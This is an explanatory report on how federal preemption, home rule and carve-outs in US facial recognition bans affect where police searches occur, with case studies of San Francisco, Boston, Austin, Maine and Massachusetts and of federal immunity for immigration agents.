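# How jurisdictional carve-outs shape where restricted AI systems end up deployed

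## Federal, state and city power over AI, and what a carve-out does

In the United States, the federal government, the fifty states and many thousands of local governments can each restrict how people and organizations use AI. Facial recognition has drawn more of these restrictions than almost any other use. A facial recognition search compares a photo of an unknown face with a database to find possible identities. Congress has passed no law governing the technology, so the rules come from states and cities. WBHM's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void*, an NPR report from 2025, cited a count of 23 states that had passed or expanded limits on collecting biometric data, which are bodily measurements, such as faceprints, that can identify a person. San Francisco barred its own departments from using facial recognition in 2019, and more than a dozen other cities followed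 within two years.

Nearly all of these rules have carve-outs, which are gaps that leave some operators, places or purposes unrestricted. A ban on police use may not cover shops, and a consent rule for shops may not cover banks. Evidence is needed to tell whether carve-outs only leave some use unaffected or attract the use that the restriction was meant to end. Answering that question first requires knowing who can legally make rules for whom.

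### How federal law overrides state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it, even when their own state's law conflicts with it. Lawyers use the term preemption when a higher government's law overrides a lower government's. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, explains how courts decide when this happens. Preemption takes three main forms.

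In express preemption, Congress states in the statute that it overrides state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from enacting laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air ...". The Supreme Court relied on those words to stop a state from enforcing guidelines on fare advertising.

Under field preemption, courts infer that states may not regulate a subject when Congress regulates it thoroughly enough or the federal interest in it is dominant enough. The registration of foreign nationals is one such field, and in 1941 the Supreme Court held that Pennsylvania could not run its own registration scheme. A state law in a preempted field is invalid even if it agrees with federal law, so in 2012 the Court struck down an Arizona law that made it a state crime to break a federal rule on carrying registration papers.

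Conflict preemption overrides a state law when no one could obey both it and federal law. In the Court's example, federal law forbids the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state forbids the sale of those with less than 8%. A looser branch of the doctrine covers state laws that stand as an obstacle to what Congress or a federal agency was trying to do. The Court used this branch in 2000 to block a claim that a carmaker should have fitted a driver's airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately left manufacturers a choice of restraints. In 2011 it let a similar claim about rear seatbelts proceed, because the choice regulators had left there was not a significant aim of the rule. The line between those two cases is hard to draw in advance, and Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have called for the Court to abandon the obstacle branch altogether.

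The result of a preemption fight is also hard to predict because courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' ordinary power to protect health, safety and welfare. Adkins and colleagues describe the Supreme Court's use of this presumption as inconsistent. After a 2016 decision, several federal appeals courts stopped applying it to express preemption clauses, while one kept it for subjects that states have historically regulated.

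Congress can also limit its own override with a savings clause, which lists the lower-level laws that a preempting statute leaves standing. The Supreme Court has twice read a savings clause that mentioned only "State" authority as protecting city ordinances as well, once for pesticide rules and once for tow trucks. A federal AI statute that saved some class of state laws would therefore probably protect city rules of the same class, unless Congress clearly provided otherwise. Some statutes expressly allow stricter local rules. Federal waste law, for example, lets states and their subdivisions impose requirements "more stringent" than the federal ones. This approach, called floor preemption, removes weaker state laws and leaves more protective ones in force.

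### Why a city answers to two governments

The Constitution does not mention cities. It reserves to the states the powers it does not give to the federal government, and a city has only the powers its state gives it, which vary from state to state. The National League of Cities traces the narrow view of city power to two 1868 decisions by the Iowa judge John F. Dillon. Under Dillon's rule, a city may exercise only the powers that its state expressly grants, those that the grant necessarily implies, and those indispensable to the city's declared purposes. Courts resolve any reasonable doubt about whether the state has granted a power against the city. A Michigan judge, Thomas Cooley, took the opposite view in 1871 and held that cities have some inherent right to govern themselves. A few states' courts followed him for a while, but the US Supreme Court sided with Dillon in 1907.

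Under Dillon's rule, a city that wanted to do anything new had to wait for a legislature that met only for short sessions every two years. From the early 1900s, many states therefore adopted home rule, a standing delegation of power that lets cities act in certain fields without asking first, though the power still belongs to the state. In California, according to the State Treasurer's *1.5.1 Charter City Powers*, a city with its own charter controls "municipal affairs" and is subject to the state's general laws on everything else, while a city without a charter has only the limited powers that state statute grants.

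Congress or the state legislature can preempt a city's AI ordinance, though the legislature can usually do so more easily. Only Congress or the federal courts can overturn a state's own AI law.

### Written carve-outs and imposed ones

Some carve-outs exist because a legislature chose them. Pittsburgh's 2020 ordinance on facial recognition provides that it "shall not affect activities related to databases, programs, and technology" that another government entity runs. According to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021), council member Ricky Burgess voted for the measure under protest, telling the council, "This does not stop facial recognition," because the city's police could still use software that other police departments produced or shared. Interest groups often lobby for such exemptions, though not always successfully. When Portland, Oregon, extended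 its ban to businesses open to the public in the same month, a local business group asked for exemptions for airlines, banks, hotels, retailers, concert venues and amusement parks, but the city did not grant them.

Other carve-outs exist because the government that wrote the rule had no power over the operator. A city cannot forbid a federal agent from running a facial recognition search, because states and their cities may not regulate the federal government directly. MuckRock's *With federal facial recognition regulation stalled, local legislators start to step in* reported in June 2019, weeks before San Francisco's ban took effect, that local ordinances could not fully limit federal use of the technology. The FBI then had access to a database of more than 640 million photos, some of them from state driver's license bureaus.

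Federal preemption can also create a carve-out in a state law by exempting some people or companies from it. Heller's 2024 law review note, *Analyzing the Legal Landscape of BIPA Preemption*, gives an example involving the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which requires private entities to get written consent before collecting face, fingerprint or voice identifiers. Two students, Jack and Jill, use school laptops that recognize their faces and voices, and Jack also clocks in by fingerprint at a pizza parlor. Neither has given written consent. Jack can sue the parlor, but Jill's claim over the laptop fails because a federal court held in 2022 that the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act preempts claims like hers. Heller's students are in high school, and the federal act protects only children under 13, so the example fits younger pupils better. Federal law thus created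 an exemption for companies that collect children's data online, which the Illinois legislature had not written into BIPA.

The distinction matters because it determines who can close the gap. Pittsburgh's council could repeal its exemption, but it could not restrict the FBI. The two kinds can overlap, though. Portland's ordinance contains one exception, for anyone who must use facial recognition to comply with federal, state or local law. The Markup's example is Customs and Border Protection at the airport. In that case, the city wrote into its ordinance a limit that federal law would have imposed anyway.

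A ban can have gaps in practice even without a carve-out. The police chief of Northampton, Massachusetts, told The Markup that the department could use facial recognition results from outside agencies and businesses despite the city's ban. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union replied that the ordinance has no carve-outs and forbids spending any resources on the technology, including staff time. If Marlow is right, a Northampton officer who used such a result would be violating the ordinance, and amending it would not help much.

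### What would count as displacement

Displacement is the movement of a restricted use to another operator or place because of the restriction. The hypothesis is that when a government restricts a use for one operator, less restricted operators take on more of that use than they otherwise would have. A stronger version holds that the use moves to the operator with the fewest restrictions, rather than the nearest or most convenient one. Either version could be false, because a restriction can have four outcomes and only one of them fits the hypothesis.

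A local restriction may stop a use of AI without moving it elsewhere. Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras offer a feature called Familiar Faces, which recognizes regular visitors. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported in November 2025 that Amazon had decided not to offer it in Illinois, Texas or Portland. Nothing suggests that this decision increased sales of the feature elsewhere.

A restricted use may move to another operator, which is called displacement. In 2024, Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do* reported on a Washington Post investigation, which found that outside agencies had attempted at least five face matches for San Francisco's police.

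Use of a restricted system may continue unchanged because the rule never covered the operator, as with federal agents at Portland's airport and retailers in cities that restrict only government use. Finally, the original operator may resume using the system because the government that imposed the restriction repeals it.

Movement and continuation look alike at first because, in both, someone is still running face searches in a city with a ban. Telling them apart takes evidence of what changed, which comes from roughly three sources.

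Timing is the simplest test for displacement. If an uncovered operator's searches rise soon after a ban, the ban may be the cause. But police forces and companies were adopting facial recognition in many places during these years, with or without bans, so a rise alone is weak evidence. Flat search numbers are more informative, because they count against displacement.

A request traceable to the restricted agency is better evidence, and good records can supply one. *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries From Federal, Out-of-State* (Zhou, 2026) describes a police audit of the city's license plate reader database, which found that a regional intelligence center had run 299 searches for federal or out-of-state agencies over about a year. These were plate searches, and the requests ran in the opposite direction, from outside agencies into the city's data, but the audit shows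 that logs can identify the agency behind a search even when another agency ran it. Facial recognition searches are seldom recorded so clearly. Miami police wrote only that they had identified protesters by "investigative means", and defense lawyers learned about the software from reporters. Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney cited in Kennedy (2024), said officers could circulate a "be on the lookout" flyer to other departments, which might then run the photo without being asked. The lack of a recorded request is therefore weak evidence that nobody made one.

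A documented request for help does not always show that a ban displaced a search. In 2020 San Francisco police sent out a bulletin asking for help identifying a man suspected of firing a gun, and the same regional center answered with a name from facial recognition software. The center's director told The Markup that the city's ban did not cover the center and that it ran a search whenever it received an identification request. The police said several officers had already recognized the man. If the center would have searched the photo with or without a ban, the search is displacement only if the police sent the bulletin because they could no longer search for themselves. One case is not enough to establish that.

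The best way to separate displaced searches from those that would have happened anyway is to compare a city that has a ban with a similar one that doesn't. In an invented example, a city's police run 100 facial recognition searches a year, and outside agencies run 10 more on the city's cases. A year after the city bans its police from searching, outside agencies are running 40. In a similar city without a ban, outside searches grew from 10 to 30 over the same year. About 20 of the first city's 30 extra outside searches would therefore probably have happened anyway, so the estimated displacement is 10. If the city's police would otherwise have kept running 100 searches, about a tenth of their searches moved and the rest stopped. The estimate depends on how well the cities match, and places that ban facial recognition may differ in their politics and policing from places that do not. If both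 cities send photos to the same regional center, the ban in one may also change what happens in the other.

### Other reasons a system ends up where it does

Restrictions are only one influence on where a system goes. Vendors sell where there are customers, so a large state or a national retail chain will attract facial recognition under almost any rules. But market size cannot be the whole explanation, because Amazon kept its feature out of Texas despite the size of its market.

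Budgets also matter. When Alameda, California, passed its ban, an assistant city manager testified that police might still benefit from FBI software during a crime spree, but that the technology was not something the city "would be paying for or directly seeking". A small department that has never owned a system and borrows a federal one would look like a case of displacement to anyone who did not check what it did before the ban.

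Legal certainty may explain the Ring case better than either. According to Biometric Update, courts in Illinois and Texas had already ruled that large technology companies could be liable for scanning faces without consent. The EFF, a digital rights group that opposes the feature, had asked Amazon whether it would also stay out of Washington state and the roughly 16 states that require opt-in consent for sensitive data. Amazon (2025) answered that it expected customers to use its products lawfully. A company that behaves this way is responding to the likelihood of a costly judgment, and an unenforced statute will do little to change where it sells.

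Federal policy affects all of these. Federal agencies decide how much facial recognition to use, and their choices can raise the number of searches in a city whatever its council does. Companies also have to guess how long state rules will last. Businesses that operate nationally argue for a uniform standard, while opponents of preemption value the states' freedom to experiment and the closer accountability of local government. In June 2026 a bipartisan pair of House members released a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The fight was still going on in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the privacy group EPIC had contested every federal preemption move since December 2025. A firm that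 expects Congress to win has less reason to rearrange its business around a state law, and may wait.

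## City and state bans on police facial recognition, and searches run by outside agencies

To run a facial recognition search, an officer submits a still image, often from a security camera, and software converts the face into numbers that describe its features. The software compares these with the numbers for faces in a database of known people, such as jail booking photos or driver's license portraits, and lists the closest candidates in order of similarity. An examiner then picks a likely match or reports none. Either answer can be wrong, and the software ranks the people in the database even if the suspect isn't among them.

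A search takes only a photo and access to a database, so someone outside the department handling the case can run it. An officer in a city with a ban can email the photo to an agency that isn't subject to one. Whether that email breaks the law depends on which actions the ban prohibits, and bans vary a good deal in this respect.

### What three city bans forbid

The code of the City and County of San Francisco (2019) makes it unlawful for any city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition on city-issued software or devices, or any information obtained from it there. The definition covers any automated or semi-automated process that helps identify or verify a person by their face. This included features built into ordinary devices, so the city had to amend the ban within months. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019) lets departments keep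 a product with built-in facial recognition if they did not buy it for that function, cannot delete the function and do not use it.

Two other clauses suggest that the ban on "information" also covers results from a neighboring department, although its literal wording covers only results from the city's own software. One excuses a department that receives facial recognition results by accident, but only if it did not "request or solicit" them and records the receipt in its annual surveillance report. This condition would be pointless if outside results were lawful anyway. The other lets departments receive information that outsiders gather with surveillance technology, except where the facial recognition ban restricts it. The police also read the ban this way. The San Francisco Police Department (2023) reports that it told every member in a January 2021 bulletin that it was unlawful to obtain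 or use facial recognition information "from city or non-city entities" outside very narrow exceptions.

San Francisco's facial recognition ban exempts the district attorney and the sheriff when they investigate or prosecute, provided they certify in writing to the city controller that a specific technology is necessary. They must also explain how the ordinance would obstruct their work, or declare that even the explanation would. Federally regulated facilities at the airport and the port are exempt from the ban, but not from the rest of the city code chapter that contains it. An emergency clause in the chapter lets departments use other surveillance technology for up to seven days without approval, but it is not among the ban's listed exceptions. Proposition E, which voters passed in March 2024, lets police try out new surveillance technology for a year before seeking the board's approval.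 It does not appear to lift the ban, which applies regardless of anything else in the chapter.

Boston's council voted unanimously for a ban in June 2020. Built In's *Boston Police Can No Longer Use Facial Recognition Software* quotes the ordinance's verbs, which are close to San Francisco's with "possess" added, and notes that the ordinance also forbids contracts with third parties for face surveillance. Connecticut Public (2020) reported that officials may not obtain face surveillance by asking third parties either. Boston police may still follow up a tip from another law enforcement agency that used the software, as long as the city did not ask for the search. Boston City Council (2021) recorded in a committee report on the ordinance that police thought one clause vague and wanted to keep BriefCam, a video analysis program, for recognizing objects and summarizing footage. The ordinance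 needs no airport exemption, because a state authority runs Logan Airport and a city ordinance does not bind it.

One paragraph of Austin City Council's police reform resolution, *Resolution No. 20200611-095* (2020), declares it city policy not to use facial recognition, or information obtained from it, for criminal investigation, law enforcement or surveillance. The resolution does not forbid ownership, but the council must approve any purchase. It also does not mention requests to outside agencies, so an Austin officer who asks a neighboring agency for a search but does not use the result has arguably complied. If police decide that an imminent threat makes the technology necessary, they may use it with the city manager's approval, and the city must promptly report the details to the council and the public. The same approval and reporting rules apply to information the city receives by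 accident. At the airport, the city follows federal requirements but is to minimize any use that those leave to its discretion.

The resolution is also weaker in form than the other two cities' ordinances, since it contains no penalty and gives residents no right to sue. In February 2026 the council passed the TRUST Act, a framework for approving surveillance technology. The text published by the City of Austin (2026) lists facial recognition among its examples. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council passes TRUST Act* reported that departments would have 270 days to write their policies and that the city manager would bring a final ordinance back in April.

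### Maine and Massachusetts: requests through a legal channel

Massachusetts and Maine instead heavily restrict police facial recognition searches and name the agencies that police may ask to run them.

The Massachusetts statute, part of the state's December 2020 police reform law, requires law enforcement agencies that want a facial recognition search to send a written request to the state's Registry of Motor Vehicles, the State Police or the FBI. They generally also need a court order, which requires reasonable grounds to believe that the information is relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation, a lower standard than the probable cause needed for a search warrant. Police do not need an order to identify a dead person or in an emergency with a substantial risk of harm. The statute also provides for yearly public counts of searches by requesting agency.

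Maine's 2021 statute reaches further. It covers public employees and officials at every level of state and local government, and it forbids them to request a search as well as to possess or use a system. Its main exception lets police ask the FBI or the state's Bureau of Motor Vehicles for a search when they have probable cause to believe that an unidentified person in an image committed a serious crime, or when they are trying to identify someone who is dead, missing or in danger. Police do not need a judge's approval, but a match alone is not probable cause for an arrest, and results obtained in breach of the law are inadmissible. Like Boston, Maine lets officials use evidence that another body produced without their asking.

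Both statutes regulate how the state's own officers request searches and create a record of those requests, but neither restricts the federal agencies that run many of the searches. An informal request is an email between two officers that people outside their departments might never see. The Massachusetts model also coexists with stricter local rules because it permits police searches without requiring them. A Boston detective can therefore comply with both state and city rules by not requesting a search.

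### One robbery photo in San Francisco

Suppose a shop's camera records a robbery in downtown San Francisco and the police have a clear still of the robber's face. The San Francisco Police Department (2022) stated in an impact report on privately owned cameras that it may not use facial recognition on their footage, and the city's ban also prohibits it. Several other bodies could lawfully run a facial recognition search on the photo.

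| Body | Does the city's ban apply? | Could it search the photo? |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco police | Yes | No |
| San Francisco district attorney or sheriff | Not for investigations, once the office has certified the need in writing | Yes, after certifying |
| Police in Daly City, the next city south | No | Yes, under Daly City's own rules |
| Northern California Regional Intelligence Center | No, according to its director | Yes |
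| A state agency, such as the California Department of Justice | No | Yes, if state law and its own policy allow |
| FBI | No, because a city cannot regulate it | Yes, for example in a bank robbery, which is a federal crime |

The regional center is a fusion center, an office where local, state and federal agencies pool information about crime. Its director says it runs a search for any identification request, which makes it the easiest of these bodies to get a search from.

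The city can control only the detective's side of the exchange. A detective who sends the center the photo and asks for a match breaks the department's rule. If the center or Daly City runs the photo unasked and sends back a name, the detective may use it as long as the department logs that it received the name. The code also requires the Board of Supervisors to approve any agreement, even an oral one, under which an outside body regularly supplies the police with surveillance data. An arrangement to receive every match the center finds would therefore need a public vote, but an occasional unsolicited match would not.

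In a Massachusetts town without its own ban, a detective with the same photo would follow a more formal process, applying to a court and then sending a written request to the State Police. The state would include the search in its count.

### What the records show

San Francisco's outside searches are the best documented because the police department had to account for them. In February 2023 it sent the Board of Supervisors a letter listing the searches it had requested since the ban took effect in July 2019. On May 20, 2020, an officer sent a fusion center analyst photos of a man suspected of forcibly robbing a woman. Eight days later the same officer sent the analyst photos from another robbery and from an assault on an elderly man. In June 2021 a second officer sent the center footage from a stabbing, and six days later sent it to the Daly City police. None of the searches produced a match.

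The department counted four requests about three incidents, but its own descriptions show four incidents. Because one request covered two of them, the outside agencies had five sets of photos to search, which probably explains why the Washington Post counted at least five searches in its 2024 investigation. Biometric Update later reported that the police had admitted to getting around the ban six times and blamed most of the violations on two officers, which suggests that the 2023 letter left out at least one request.

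The first requests came ten months after the ban took effect and about four months before the department's first training on it, in September 2020. Ignorance is a plausible excuse for those requests, but a less plausible one for the requests of June 2021, which came nearly five months after a bulletin forbade them. The department's internal affairs division investigated the 2020 requests, and a civilian agency, the Department of Police Accountability, investigated the 2021 requests.

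When the searches in the stabbing case failed, the police sent three alerts asking officers in their own and other departments whether anyone knew the suspect. A San Francisco officer recognized him, and police made an arrest.

The Post reported more searches for Austin than for San Francisco, but in less detail. PetaPixel's *Police Are Getting Around Legally Banned Facial Recognition* (2024) reports that the Post's reporters obtained police documents through public records requests and from people who shared them on condition of anonymity. They found that Austin police had received at least 13 face searches from a neighboring department since the 2020 ban, or roughly three a year. Like San Francisco's figure, this is a minimum.

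San Francisco's official log omits the one case in the city in which an outside search is known to have produced a name. In that 2020 gun case, reported by The Markup, the fusion center gave police a name in response to a bulletin. The police department's 2023 letter on outside searches, which covers requests, does not include the case. Even if the police regarded the bulletin as a general appeal and the name as unsolicited, the ordinance still required them to log it.

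The San Francisco Police Department's page of surveillance reports has annual reports on license plate readers, gunshot sensors and private cameras through 2024, but the 2023 letter is still its only report on facial recognition. Officers may have made no requests since then. But the page would look similar even if they had, because annual reports cover only technologies that the board has approved, and a banned technology has no report of its own.

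Secure Justice, a nonprofit, sued San Francisco in July 2024. KALW (2024) reported that the suit relies on officers' emails and alleges that the police department left several outside searches out of its annual reports. The suit also challenges other surveillance, including the Human Services Agency's monitoring of social media. By October 2025, the plaintiffs were alleging 42 instances, according to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025), though that count may include more than face searches.

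The Markup's 2021 survey of cities with bans found other police departments, including Northampton's, that were open about accepting outside search results and considered this lawful. The survey also described how searches can begin without a request from the city. When the FBI published photos of people at the January 2021 Capitol riot and asked for help with names, Miami's police assigned two detectives to run the faces through Clearview AI, a commercial facial recognition app. Police in any city can publish a photo in the same way.

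### What counts this small can prove

These records show that officers in cities with bans have asked outside agencies for searches, and that some did so after their department had told them not to. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. A reporter can find a request only if an officer wrote it down, the department kept the message, and someone then released or leaked it, so requests made by phone are missed. A records request can also turn up nothing even when nobody is withholding documents. Feathers, in *Facial recognition audit logs/usage statistics (Austin Police Department)*, asked Austin's police for logs of facial recognition use, and the request produced no documents. A department that relies on outside agencies for searches has no logs to release, because the agencies that ran the searches hold them.

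The larger difficulty is that police in all three cities had no system in use that a ban could have moved elsewhere. TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition* reported that the city's police were not using the technology when the board voted in May 2019, though they had run a trial between 2013 and 2017. Austin's police wrote in response to a records request, published as MuckRock's *Facial recognition software and marketing* (2019), that they had checked with their technology unit and the regional intelligence center and had no such software. The City of Boston was also not using facial recognition when its council voted.

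The outside searches therefore cannot be in-house searches that moved elsewhere, which leaves two explanations. Officers may have borrowed searches from neighbors before the ban, in which case the ban failed to stop an existing practice. Or, without the ban, the department might have bought its own system by now, and the borrowing replaces searches it would have run itself. Only the second is displacement. Nobody has published a count of outside requests from before the bans, which could help distinguish the two. The fusion center's logs might allow a comparison with similar cities that have no ban, but the emails released by the restricted departments do not.

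Even if all 42 instances in the San Francisco lawsuit were face searches, they would come to fewer than one a month over the five years before the suit. A city that had moved a routine investigative tool to its neighbors would probably show far more. The license plate audit that Zhou described found 299 searches in about a year. KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies* adds that each request went to between 531 and 763 other agencies at the same time. Plate readers work through a network built for sharing, while officers passed the known face searches to one another by hand. If agencies connect their face databases in the same way, the volume could rise quickly, and the evidence would improve.

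Statistical research on police facial recognition has mostly studied adoption. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (Thaddeus Johnson, Natasha Johnson and colleagues, 2024) compared 268 cities between 1997 and 2020 and associated adoption with lower rates of violent felonies and homicide. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (2022), linked adoption to a wider gap between Black and white arrest rates. Neither study measures the searches that one department runs for another. A city that gets searches from an outside agency would therefore look like a city without the technology, which blurs the comparison between adopters and non-adopters. Cities that adopt also tend to buy other equipment around the same time, so the crime result is suggestive at best.

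### The silver platter and its reverse

American courts faced an earlier version of this problem in evidence law. In 1914, in *Weeks v. United States*, the Supreme Court barred federal prosecutors from using evidence that federal officers had seized illegally. The rule did not cover state officers. If state police searched a house illegally and gave what they found to federal agents, federal prosecutors could use it, as long as the agents had taken no part in the search. In 1949 Justice Felix Frankfurter described such evidence as turned over "on a silver platter", and the rule allowing it became known as the silver platter doctrine.

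The Court ended the practice in *Elkins v. United States* (1960). Oregon officers had searched a home for obscene films and found recordings of intercepted telephone calls. Oregon courts held the search unlawful. Federal agents then took the recordings from state officials' bank deposit box under a warrant, and the recordings were used to convict James Elkins and another man. By five votes to four, the Court ruled that federal courts must exclude evidence from a state search that would have violated the Constitution had federal officers carried it out. Justice Potter Stewart reasoned that the old rule gave federal officers a motive to stay out of state searches and tacitly encourage state officers to search unconstitutionally. A year later, *Mapp v. Ohio* applied the exclusionary rule to state courts.

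A city ban creates an incentive like the one in *Elkins*, since in both cases the restricted officer gains from an unrestricted colleague's work. But the Court's solution is hard to apply to city bans. The Oregon search violated the Constitution, which bound both sets of officers. A Daly City officer who runs a San Francisco photo breaks no rule that applies in Daly City, and the Supreme Court has not held that comparing a photo with a police database is a search under the Fourth Amendment. A court therefore has no violation by the outside agency to punish.

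Facial recognition searches run by outside agencies more closely resemble the "reverse silver platter," in which a federal agent lawfully gathers evidence that a state officer could not, because the state constitution is more protective than the federal one, and hands it to state prosecutors. State courts disagree about whether prosecutors can use such evidence. In *State v. Mollica* (1989), New Jersey's supreme court held that they could use hotel telephone records that FBI agents had obtained without the warrant state law would have required, provided the agents had acted lawfully and independently and state officers had not directed or collaborated in the search. In *State v. Cardenas-Alvarez* (2001), by contrast, New Mexico's supreme court applied the state constitution to evidence that federal Border Patrol agents had seized at a checkpoint, because prosecutors were offering it in a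 state court.

Much like the exemptions in San Francisco and Boston, New Jersey's test depends on whether the restricted officers asked for the help. New Mexico's rule depends on where the evidence ends up, whether or not they asked. A facial recognition law based on that principle would be much harder to get around.

A city ordinance binds the city's officials but cannot decide what evidence a state court admits. Suppression is even harder in California, because voters amended the state constitution in 1982 to keep relevant evidence in criminal trials, with few exceptions beyond those the federal Constitution requires. A San Francisco defendant who proved that police had found him through a forbidden request to another agency would therefore probably fail to suppress the match on that ground, although the breach might still embarrass the prosecution. A state legislature has more power to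 exclude such evidence, as Maine's rule shows.

### The police case for access, and bans on asking

The case for letting police ask outside agencies to run searches is easiest to see in San Francisco's log. The four crimes were two violent robberies, an assault on an elderly man and a stabbing, and in each the police had pictures of a suspect but no name. A search takes little effort, and officers must still corroborate any lead. If a neighboring city's police may lawfully run a photo for their own robbery case, it is hard to explain to a San Francisco robbery victim why her case can't get the same search. Fortune (2019) quoted the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposed San Francisco's ban, as arguing that good oversight and guidance would be enough to ensure proper use.

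The argument for letting police act on results they did not request is stronger. An officer can hardly be expected to ignore a credible name for a violent suspect because of the software that produced it, and often will not know what that software was. Nearly every ban makes some allowance for such results.

Supporters of the bans reply that a search run by an outside agency has all the faults of one run in-house, with less supervision. In Boston, councilor Ricardo Arroyo based his case on the technology's errors with people of color, and those errors remain when another department runs the software. The department requesting the search also has no policy, training or audit for a tool that it officially does not use, and defendants may never learn that the tool played a part. Chesa Boudin, the former district attorney, told the Post, as quoted by Biometric Update, "Police are using it but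 not saying they are using it." The police case for access is plausible, but the outside searches so far give it little support. None of San Francisco's five requested searches produced a match, though five are too few to show that the tool is useless.

To cover searches by outside agencies, drafters usually ban requesting a search as well as using the technology. Berkeley forbids its city manager, and anyone acting on the manager's behalf, to "obtain, retain, request, access, or use" the technology or information from it. The word "request" matters when a search fails. Every request in San Francisco's log came back empty, so the officers had arguably obtained nothing, and under a ban that covered only obtaining and using results, they could argue that they had done nothing wrong. Under a ban on requests, an officer commits the violation by sending the email, whatever the search finds.

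Northampton's ordinance does not mention requests to outside agencies, but it covers them because it makes it unlawful to "expend any City resources" to obtain face surveillance (City of Northampton, 2019). The police chief reads the ordinance more loosely, which shows that a department may not accept that it covers these requests.

Even a well-drafted ban on requests applies only to the city's own officers, and not when they are working under federal authority, for example on a joint task force. It cannot forbid an outside agency to search a photo it already has or, where the law covers only government, a shop to run its own search. The exemption for unsolicited results is the easiest weakness to exploit. On most readings, a reply to the kind of lookout flyer that Boudin described would count as unsolicited. Berkeley's text excuses evidence that "was not intentionally solicited", so the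 case would depend on the officer's intention. If officers had to log every photo they send outside the department and ask how each returned name was produced, an auditor would have something to check, though a determined officer could still avoid the log by using the telephone.

Enforcement is the other limit on these bans. People affected by a violation in San Francisco can sue the city and recover their legal fees if they win, but they must first notify the city and give it 30 days to correct the violation. Since an amendment in December 2019, they cannot get relief for a violation that the city corrects in time. A single search takes minutes, so the city could argue that it had corrected the violation by retraining the officer. The original ordinance, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019), called for "legally enforceable safeguards" before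 any surveillance technology was used. A bill that Supervisor Matt Dorsey introduced in September 2025, still pending in July 2026, would make suits under the law considerably more expensive to bring.

Outside scrutiny of the city's compliance is also likely to become less frequent. The San Francisco Office of the Controller (2025) audited the ordinance in October 2025. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the auditors criticized how easily law enforcement agencies can claim exemptions and found that no city body was formally responsible for monitoring surveillance technology, which at least 22 city units use. In July 2026 the supervisors took up a 362-page bill to tidy the city's codes. One clause would have the controller audit surveillance compliance every five years instead of every year. Mission Local (2026) reported that the board passed the bill by 7 votes to 4, over objections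 to the changes in surveillance reporting, among others. Lee Hepner, who helped write the 2019 law, warned before the vote that in five years the city could lawfully erase the data an auditor would need.

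## Federal agents, and local police working under federal authority

The outside agencies known to have searched photos for police in San Francisco and Austin were local or regional, so a state legislature could restrict them, but states have no such power over federal agencies. Since mid-2025, federal immigration agents have used a phone app to scan people's faces on American streets, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has planned a similar app for local police who enforce immigration law on its behalf.

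### Why a local ban does not bind a federal agent

The rule that keeps states from controlling federal work, now called intergovernmental immunity, dates from *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). In 1818 Maryland taxed banks that operated in the state without a state charter, and James McCulloch, the cashier of the Bank of the United States in Baltimore, refused to pay. The Supreme Court sided with the bank, which Congress had created. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that states have no power to "retard, impede, burden, or in any manner control" the operation of valid federal laws. Otherwise the voters of one state could use taxes to destroy an institution that served the whole country.

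In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Court applied the rule to a Post Office employee whom Maryland had convicted of driving a mail truck without a state license. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the state could not make the driver pass a competence test before he did his federal duties. But Holmes added that federal employees have no general immunity from state law, and that a local rule on how to turn at street corners might well apply to them. A facial recognition ban resembles the license requirement more than the turning rule, because it would restrict which tools a federal agency's agents may use.

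*United States v. Washington* (2022) restated the test for federal immunity from state law. Washington State had made it easier for sick workers at Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site, to win compensation, but only if they worked for federal contractors there. The Court unanimously struck down the law. A state may not regulate the United States directly or discriminate against it or those it deals with, according to the test, which the Illinois Attorney General's *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026) quotes. A state law that forbade only immigration agents to scan faces would fail on both counts. A law covering every police officer in the state would not discriminate, but it would still regulate federal agents directly. Congress can waive the immunity if it does so clearly, but it has not done so for facial recognition.

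The protection also extends to federal contractors, though less completely. A 2019 California law would have phased out privately run detention centers, which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relied on in the state. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled 8 to 3 that the law was probably unconstitutional as applied to ICE's contractor, because it would have let California override ICE's decisions about how to detain people. But states can impose some ordinary rules on companies that serve the federal government. In 1990 the Supreme Court let North Dakota require labels on liquor that out-of-state suppliers sold to military bases there.

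NEC, a Japanese technology company, is the most important contractor for facial recognition. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* (2026) reports that DHS's public inventory of its AI systems lists NEC as the vendor of the agents' app. Under *GEO Group*, a state probably could not forbid NEC from supplying ICE, but it could probably enforce its wage laws against the company. Whether a state could also enforce against NEC a general law requiring companies to get consent before collecting face scans would probably depend on how much compliance interfered with the agents' work.

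### What a state can refuse to do

The Constitution also bars the federal government from ordering states or their officers to carry out federal programs, a limit known as the anticommandeering rule. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not require local police chiefs and sheriffs to check the backgrounds of handgun buyers. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court applied the rule to a federal law that barred states from legalizing sports betting, because it saw no real difference between ordering a legislature to pass a law and forbidding it to pass one.

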